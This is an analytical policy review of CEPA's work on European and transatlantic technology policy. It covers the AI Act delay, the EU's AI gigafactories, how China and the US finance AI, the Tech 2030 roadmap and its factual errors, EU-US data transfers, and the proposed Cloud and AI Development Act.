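The complaint about uncertainty is fair. The Act lists the areas it considers high-risk, but a company whose software sorts job applications, for example, still has to work out whether its product counts. A postponement gives regulators time to settle these questions. It also leaves job applicants and others without the law's protection for another sixteen months and penalizes companies that prepared on time. Bologa seems right that the delay is justified only if companies know by the end of it what they have to do.

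The case for the rules on general-purpose models is stronger, and the industry's own demands support it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine models, and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of this became law in Europe in August 2025 and that Amodei didn't mention it. The overlap is only partial, since the Act does not limit the pace of development or let competitors agree to slow down together. But it binds every company that offers such a model in Europe, which gives each of them some assurance that its rivals are paying for safety work too, an assurance the signatories of the July statement lack.

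Bandwidth has published little about the AI Act recently. None of the 60 headlines and summaries names the Act or its code of practice, even though the Commission gained its power to fine model makers in August 2026. The closest is a September 10 article on laws that require labels on AI-generated content, which the AI Act also requires. CEPA warned in its summary that the results "may mislead".

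### Whether Europe should build its own computing capacity

An AI gigafactory is a very large data center for training and running AI models. The European Commission wants seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and about four times as powerful as the data centers now running in the EU. Together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centers, according to the Associated Press's *EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap* (2026). The Commission is offering €10 billion in public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. It opened the bidding in July 2026 and, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), is expected to choose the winners in early 2027.

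Christopher Cytera, a fellow of the program with a background in the semiconductor business, supports the spending on gigafactories but disagrees with the reasoning behind it. Cytera (2026) argues in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, published on September 28, that the name "gigafactory" misleads people because these facilities will use chips rather than make them. The chips will come from American firms such as Nvidia and AMD, which have them made mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. He doesn't consider this a failure, because no country can reproduce the whole supply chain, which includes American design, Dutch lithography machines, German optics, Japanese materials and assembly in Southeast Asia.

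So he thinks Europe should try to become indispensable rather than self-sufficient. He would ask of any investment, "does it make Europe harder to bypass?" His model is NanoIC, a €2.5 billion facility in Belgium that opened in February, where companies and researchers can test advanced chip technology before committing to mass production. For the gigafactories, he wants open software that works with different suppliers' equipment, so that customers aren't tied to one American vendor.

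This is good advice about chips but a weaker criticism of the gigafactories. Cytera himself says the plan relies on imported processors, so it is hardly an attempt at self-sufficiency. The Commission also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip supply, in June. European leaders have a narrower fear, that foreign governments could "weaponize" the technology Europe depends on. A gigafactory would help with part of that, because if Washington cut off access to American cloud services, a data center in Europe under European control could keep running on the chips it already had, though it couldn't easily replace or add to them. Being indispensable would protect Europe differently, by giving it something to threaten in return.

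Cytera's doubts about demand are more serious. Without enough paying users, he warns, a gigafactory would become "an expensive and wasteful public customer" of American suppliers. Rather than wait for a gigafactory, Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, has announced a $1.2 billion investment in a data center in Sweden and raised money for another near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The budget is also tight. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Seven sites would therefore cost at least €28–35 billion, while the Commission's plan totals €30 billion even if private investors provide everything it hopes for.

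Choosing sites for gigafactories is another problem. CEPS (2025), the Brussels institute, recommended putting them where clean power is cheapest, since spreading them across many countries might not meet their energy needs. But those places may be far from users, and distance adds delay when people use a trained model. Remote gigafactories would be better suited to training models, and Europe has few companies that train large ones.

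Echikson (2026) reported in *Data Centers Move Center Stage* on August 27 that strong majorities on both sides of the Atlantic opposed building AI data centers, and suggested that China could benefit.

### How China compares

The day after his gigafactory article, Cytera published *The AI Financial Fault Line* (2026), an article on whether China could keep building through a financial crisis that stopped its rivals. It starts with how American companies pay for AI. Suppliers increasingly finance their own customers. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power costs for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, and OpenAI will buy Nvidia's chips in return. The chip designer Marvell gave Google the right to acquire up to $12.2 billion of Marvell's shares, depending largely on how many chips Google buys.

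Such deals work well while demand grows. But if demand disappoints, a supplier can lose sales, face claims on its guarantees and lose value on its stakes in customers at the same time. Private investors may then demand immediate cuts. China relies more on state funds, state banks and local governments, which can refinance weak projects and keep buying from domestic suppliers when returns are low. China "may waste more capital", Cytera writes, but its industry can keep learning while competitors pause.

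The Nvidia deal fits this account better than the Marvell one. OpenAI needs outside money to build at this scale, so Nvidia is taking on real risk. Google can pay for its own chips, and the share offer is closer to a discount for a large customer.

Cytera writes that an American crash "would not automatically make China the winner", because local governments in China already carry heavy debts, state banks may keep bad projects alive, and Chinese companies lack the most advanced chips. He recommends that American and European regulators make companies disclose vendor guarantees and similar commitments, and that banks test how projects would hold up if chip rental prices fell or a customer defaulted. These rules would expose the finances of Google, a CEPA donor, as well as those of other companies.

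A commentary in Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, challenges Cytera's comparison. It agrees that the United States risks a bubble, but argues that China invests too little and could fall behind permanently if its slump in spending continues. In its view, the American stock market boom is useful because AI benefits society more than it benefits investors, who would otherwise spend too little on it. China lacks such a market and has to make up for it with state money. Cytera shows that Beijing can keep spending through a downturn, but that ability is worth much less if Beijing is spending too little to begin with.

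Bandwidth's writers are more divided over China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cytera cites a US government commission's argument that these models help spread Chinese standards, cloud services and chips abroad. A December 15, 2025 article that CEPA lists as *The AI Kill Switch* called it risky for American and European entrepreneurs to rely on them. By August 2026 another writer was arguing that bans on Chinese models "will backfire", and that America's advantage depends on competition and computing power. Both could be right, since a model can be risky to rely on and still not worth banning.

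## The Tech 2030 plan for US-European cooperation

CEPA published *Tech 2030: A Roadmap for Europe-US Tech Cooperation* on September 30, 2025. The paper is CEPA's fullest account of what it wants Europe and the United States to do together on technology. Members of the International Leadership Council, CEPA's advisory body, led the project. The co-chairs were Carl Bildt, the former Swedish prime minister, and Anja Manuel, who runs the Aspen Security Forum and co-founded a consultancy. Their advisers included Alina Polyakova, CEPA's president; Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament; and Molly Montgomery, the Meta policy director on CEPA's board. CEPA also thanked Karan Bhatia of Google, Ronan Murphy, and two of the program's fellows, Nicklas Lundblad and Elly Rostoum.

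The plan carries CEPA's usual note that opinions belong to the authors and may not represent CEPA, but CEPA is the only author named. According to a second note, the content does not necessarily reflect the views of any council member or adviser. Nobody who worked on the plan is therefore committed to any particular proposal, but the plan is hard to separate from CEPA, which makes it a better guide to CEPA's position than any article in Bandwidth.

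### Why the two sides need each other

CEPA writes that the United States and Europe already see dependence on Chinese technology as a threat. The EU has put tariffs on Chinese electric cars and is trying to get Chinese equipment out of Europe's phone networks, while the United States restricts exports of key technologies to China. CEPA argues that neither can safely compete with China alone, but that their strengths complement each other. The United States leads in AI, chip design and reusable rockets. Europe has the machines that make advanced chips, well-funded quantum research and 450 million consumers. CEPA concludes that the two should align their policies so that they, rather than China, set the rules for new technology.

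To show how much is at stake, CEPA cites $1.3 trillion in goods trade across the Atlantic in 2023 and an American surplus of $71.1 billion in services.

The weakest part of CEPA's argument is the claim that neither side can manage alone. CEPA says European companies "will not compete directly with the US on scale", which explains Europe's need for America much better than America's need for Europe. Its best evidence that America needs Europe is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of the most advanced chips has to buy. Other examples are less convincing. CEPA credits a Hungarian engineer with creating Microsoft Office, but Charles Simonyi did that work in the United States for an American company, so he is as much an example of Europe losing talent.

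The US and Europe can also benefit from their complementary strengths without much government action. American chip companies already rely on ASML's machines through ordinary trade. Governments matter most where they could interrupt that trade, and CEPA's most useful proposals address that risk.

### The eight deals

CEPA proposes eight deals on which it thinks Brussels and Washington could quickly find common ground.

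| Subject | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| AI export controls | Continued European access to American technology, and a single European control list |
| Data flows | Keep the agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States |
| AI standards | Cooperation between American and European standards bodies |
| Quantum computing | Coordinated standards for encryption that quantum computers can't break |
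| Space | Joint investment in satellites, launch sites and dealing with debris |
| Semiconductors | A joint strategy on chips that includes Britain |
| Defense | Shared research and procurement as NATO members spend more |
| Critical minerals | Pooled development finance to reduce dependence on China |

On export controls, CEPA says Washington should convince Europeans that it won't use a "kill switch", meaning a sudden block on advanced technology, and should let all European countries keep buying it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that treated EU members differently, giving ten of them largely unrestricted access to advanced AI chips but setting limits for the other 17, including Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. CEPA also says Europe should adopt one list of controlled technologies and common checks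 on who ends up using them.

CEPA understates the EU's powers when it writes that Brussels can currently only advise national governments on these controls. A binding EU regulation already contains a common list of civilian goods with military uses. But national governments decide who gets a license and can add items of their own, so CEPA's complaint about inconsistency is fair.

The deal on AI standards would cover testing and measurement. A standard might specify how to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. CEPA wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to cooperate with its European counterparts. If both sides accepted the same tests, companies would not have to evaluate a model twice, and regulators could compare results. CEPA also wants closer scrutiny of who has access to Western AI research, because companies and universities still work with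 partners in China and Russia.

Even with shared tests, Europe and the United States would differ on what happens when a model fails one. European law requires the maker to reduce severe risks, while the American center's standards are voluntary. CEPA proposes that Europe adapt how it applies the AI Act without giving up its aim of safe and ethical AI, and asks for no change in American law. The EU has since moved somewhat closer to CEPA's position by postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk uses.

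For semiconductors, CEPA wants to combine American chip design with European manufacturing equipment to counter China's ambitions. CEPA would include Britain because Arm, a company founded in Cambridge, designs the power-efficient chips in mobile phones. ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. CEPA describes this as a monopoly on "ultraviolet" machines, but Japanese companies sell older types.

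The proposal leaves out the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea that Cytera described, and *Tech 2030* doesn't mention Taiwan at all. CEPA also doesn't say what the pact would require anyone to do. An obvious subject is the sale of chipmaking machines to China, which the Dutch government already restricts under American pressure. Tighter limits would reduce ASML's sales in one of its largest markets, so a serious pact would have to settle who bears that loss. The closest existing agreement is probably the Pax Silica declaration, which the Commission has signed. That coalition includes Japan and South Korea, so it fits the supply chain better than CEPA's version.

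It is also unclear where the two sides would negotiate all this. The Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021 for US-EU talks, brought ministers together six times under President Biden. CEPA sees "little chance" of another formal body like it and suggests using the G7, which France chairs in 2026. The G7 can agree on priorities, but it has no permanent staff and is poorly suited to working out the details of a control list or a testing standard.

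### What each side would have to give up

Europe gets the longest list of demands. CEPA wants the EU to think "very carefully" before using the penalties in the DMA and the DSA, and countries that tax digital services to reconsider those taxes. It tells the EU to "put down the quill" instead of adding more rules, such as the planned Digital Fairness Act. It also wants Europe to finish its single market, let companies register once for the whole EU and make it easier for them to raise money.

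CEPA makes fewer recommendations for Washington, which it says should restore trust in American exports, protect the data agreement and cooperate on standards. It also criticizes Trump's tariff threats, saying they undermined American demands for higher European defense spending and encouraged Europeans to look for domestic suppliers.

The plan devotes three paragraphs to American companies, under the heading "US Tech Must Lead". CEPA advises them to lobby for policies that defend their interests without putting themselves at the center of a European backlash, but it doesn't ask them to change how they do business.

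Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because Europe has more catching up to do and many of the economic proposals come from reports the EU already has, written by former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. But CEPA gives no source for its claim that some European technology companies spend up to a third of their engineering resources on complying with digital rules.

The advice on fines is harder to defend. CEPA argues that they "will not make European tech firms more competitive but will antagonize the US". But fines are mainly meant to stop companies from breaking the law, and CEPA doesn't say what would stop them instead. If regulators hold back because Washington objects, companies will learn to complain there, as Meta's policy chief had threatened to do that February. The best argument for restraint is that American tariffs would hurt European exporters who have nothing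 to do with the dispute. That may justify care over timing, but a law would be weak if the EU enforced it only when Washington didn't mind.

Anda Bologa, the program's senior researcher, had called six months earlier for faster penalties under the DSA during elections. CEPA's institutional position on this question is closer to that of its corporate donors than hers is.

### The dispute over digital sovereignty

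CEPA recommends "digital pragmatism rather than digital sovereignty". It accepts that Europe should build up its own capabilities and even "reduce reliance upon the US overall", but it opposes a "protectionist creed" that shuts out foreign suppliers. On the project's web page, CEPA warns more bluntly that a renewed push for digital sovereignty could hold Europe back.

The argument for sovereignty rests on what a foreign government can make its companies do. After the Trump administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft canceled his email account, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026). Microsoft has said it never stopped serving the court itself. Even so, the incident made a "kill switch" seem much less hypothetical to Europeans, because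 a hospital or tax office that runs on an American cloud service could be exposed to the same kind of order. Confidentiality is also at risk because the US CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American-controlled providers even when they store it in Europe.

Europe would find it hard to switch suppliers in a crisis. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) cites a study for the Parliament that found that American companies dominate almost all the major layers of software. It adds that Washington has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. A country that can't replace its supplier is less able to refuse what the supplier's government wants. For essential services, even a small chance of losing access may therefore justify paying for an alternative.

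CEPA answers that it is "impractical for Europe to digitize without working with US companies" and recommends open-source AI models. It also cites Draghi as putting the cost of investment in technology at up to €800 billion. Draghi's figure is for extra annual investment across the whole economy, including energy and defense, so it greatly overstates the cost of technology alone.

The practical objection to excluding American suppliers is still strong, because excluding them would leave many Europeans with worse or more expensive services now to protect them from a cutoff that may never happen. But CEPA's remedy for a cutoff is an American assurance, which a president could withdraw in the crisis when Europe needed it. Its answer therefore works badly for the systems a state can't do without, though it works well for most office software.

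### Errors of fact

CEPA says that the $1.3 trillion in transatlantic goods trade is almost 40% more than American trade with China, which would put trade with China at about $930 billion. But American goods trade with China was about $575 billion in 2023, so either one of CEPA's numbers is wrong or they measure different things. CEPA also dates its figures for American technology investment in Europe to 2024, but its footnote cites official statistics for 2023.

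Another figure is implausible. CEPA writes that Google agreed to invest "billions" in Poland, "amounting to" an estimated 8% increase in the country's GDP. Eight percent of Poland's GDP is more than $70 billion. The estimate probably refers to what widespread use of AI could add to the economy, not to the effect of Google's investment.

In the section on quantum technology, CEPA writes that the first long-distance quantum-secured link, between Shanghai and Beijing, opened "last year", but its footnote cites an announcement from September 2017. The error looks like carelessness rather than spin, because the correct date would have strengthened CEPA's argument by giving China a lead of several years.

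The most serious mistake concerns the Data Privacy Framework, the 2023 agreement that lets companies freely send Europeans' personal data to participating American organizations. CEPA says Europe's "highest court" has ruled it adequate. The ruling came from the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, which dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, on September 3, 2025. The highest court, the Court of Justice, had struck down both earlier agreements, as noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) pointed out on the day of the General Court's ruling. noyb is the privacy group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose cases led to both Court of Justice decisions.

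CEPA had good reason to be more careful. On the day of the ruling, Euronews reported that Latombe might appeal and quoted an expert who cited the higher court's "two out of two strike rate" against such agreements. In November, Nash (2025) still called the framework "legally untested at the Court of Justice" in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*.

### Reception in Italy

In 2026, the Italian media group Formiche organized a forum on the plan in Rome at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. According to We the Italians' *Transatlantic tech alliance in focus at Rome forum*, policymakers, diplomats, technology executives and analysts took part, and the main message was the same as CEPA's, that the US and Europe must cooperate to compete with China.

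That account came from Decode39, a sister outlet of Formiche, so it was hardly independent. Decode39's *CEPA report outlines how the U.S. and Europe can join forces* summarized all eight deals without criticizing any and repeated the $1.3 trillion figure. The forum shows that CEPA can present its ideas to European politicians, but it is weaker evidence that any of them changed their minds.

### What has happened to three of the proposals

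**Data transfers.** Both governments have followed CEPA's advice to defend the Data Privacy Framework, but the framework is in more legal danger now than when CEPA wrote. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He argues that the American body that reviews Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not properly independent. He also objects that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or other authority, and that the president can secretly change the purposes of that collection.

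A second threat came from the US Supreme Court, which on June 29, 2026, upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of personal data. According to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC 259 times. Schrems called on the European Commission to withdraw the decision.

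Officials on both sides disagree with him. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported on November 19 that the American director of the framework saw no "practical impact", because the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. That is true, but the objection is about who controls the FTC. The EU's data protection board thought the question serious enough to ask for a review.

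Latombe's appeal was still pending then, and more than 3,700 organizations were using the framework. Even if he lost, that might not settle the matter. The General Court judged American protections as they stood when the Commission approved the framework in 2023, as IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains. Schrems is preparing a new case based on what has changed since.

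**American exports to allies.** Washington had accepted much of what CEPA wanted before the plan came out. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports to allies. In a joint statement on trade that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with Washington's. The United States promised to try to make such sales easier once those requirements were in place. CEPA welcomes the trade agreement but doesn't mention that it covered chips.

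These are political commitments, and they have not restored European trust. In June 2026, European leaders were still worried about a cutoff, ABC News reported. The stakes have also grown because the planned AI gigafactories would together need at least 700,000 advanced chips.

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a "technological sovereignty" package, which sounds like a rejection of CEPA's advice to choose pragmatism over sovereignty. The Commission's *Communication on European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* lists four parts: a second Chips Act to strengthen the semiconductor industry, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software, and a roadmap for digital technology in energy. The Commission also wants to triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years.

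The cloud act matters most to American companies. It would create four levels of assurance for cloud services, and public bodies would decide which level a contract requires. The levels are not a condition for doing business in the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, so private customers could still choose any cloud service.

The table combines descriptions of the levels from Lawfare, Inside Global Tech (2026) and the law firm William Fry with estimates of how much public-sector work would fall under each level. The 9% is the remainder after subtracting the published estimates for the other three levels from 100%.

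| Level | Main requirement | Share of public-sector work | Open to American providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provider based in the EU that keeps data there | About 70% | Yes, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Extra safeguards against foreign influence | About 20% | Possibly, if they separate their European operations |
| 3 | European ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries | About 9% | Not in practice |
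| 4 | European control of the software too, with no exceptions | About 1% | No |

American providers would therefore lose access to roughly a tenth of public-sector work. An association of large American technology companies nevertheless called the proposal a "progressive market shutdown", while a Euractiv article described it as "keen to keep Americans on side", according to FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026). Euractiv's description is more accurate. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Open Future's Zuzanna Warso argue that the act would mostly preserve the status quo, and they criticize it for ignoring dependence on foreign hardware.

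In substance, the proposal is fairly close to CEPA's pragmatic approach, but it also protects a small core of sensitive systems, which CEPA's plan does not. It could still become stricter. In mid-November 2026 it was still a proposal, and members of the European Parliament were calling for greater European control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

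The exception at level 3 offers Washington a way to make CEPA's "kill switch" assurance firmer. According to William Fry, the conditions for approving a foreign country include an EU finding that it protects personal data adequately, an open market for European cloud providers, and no power to force companies to disrupt their services. The CLOUD Act is already an obstacle to American companies at this level, so the United States would probably have to change its law to qualify. If the Court of Justice strikes down the Data Privacy Framework, the United States would also fail the data protection condition.
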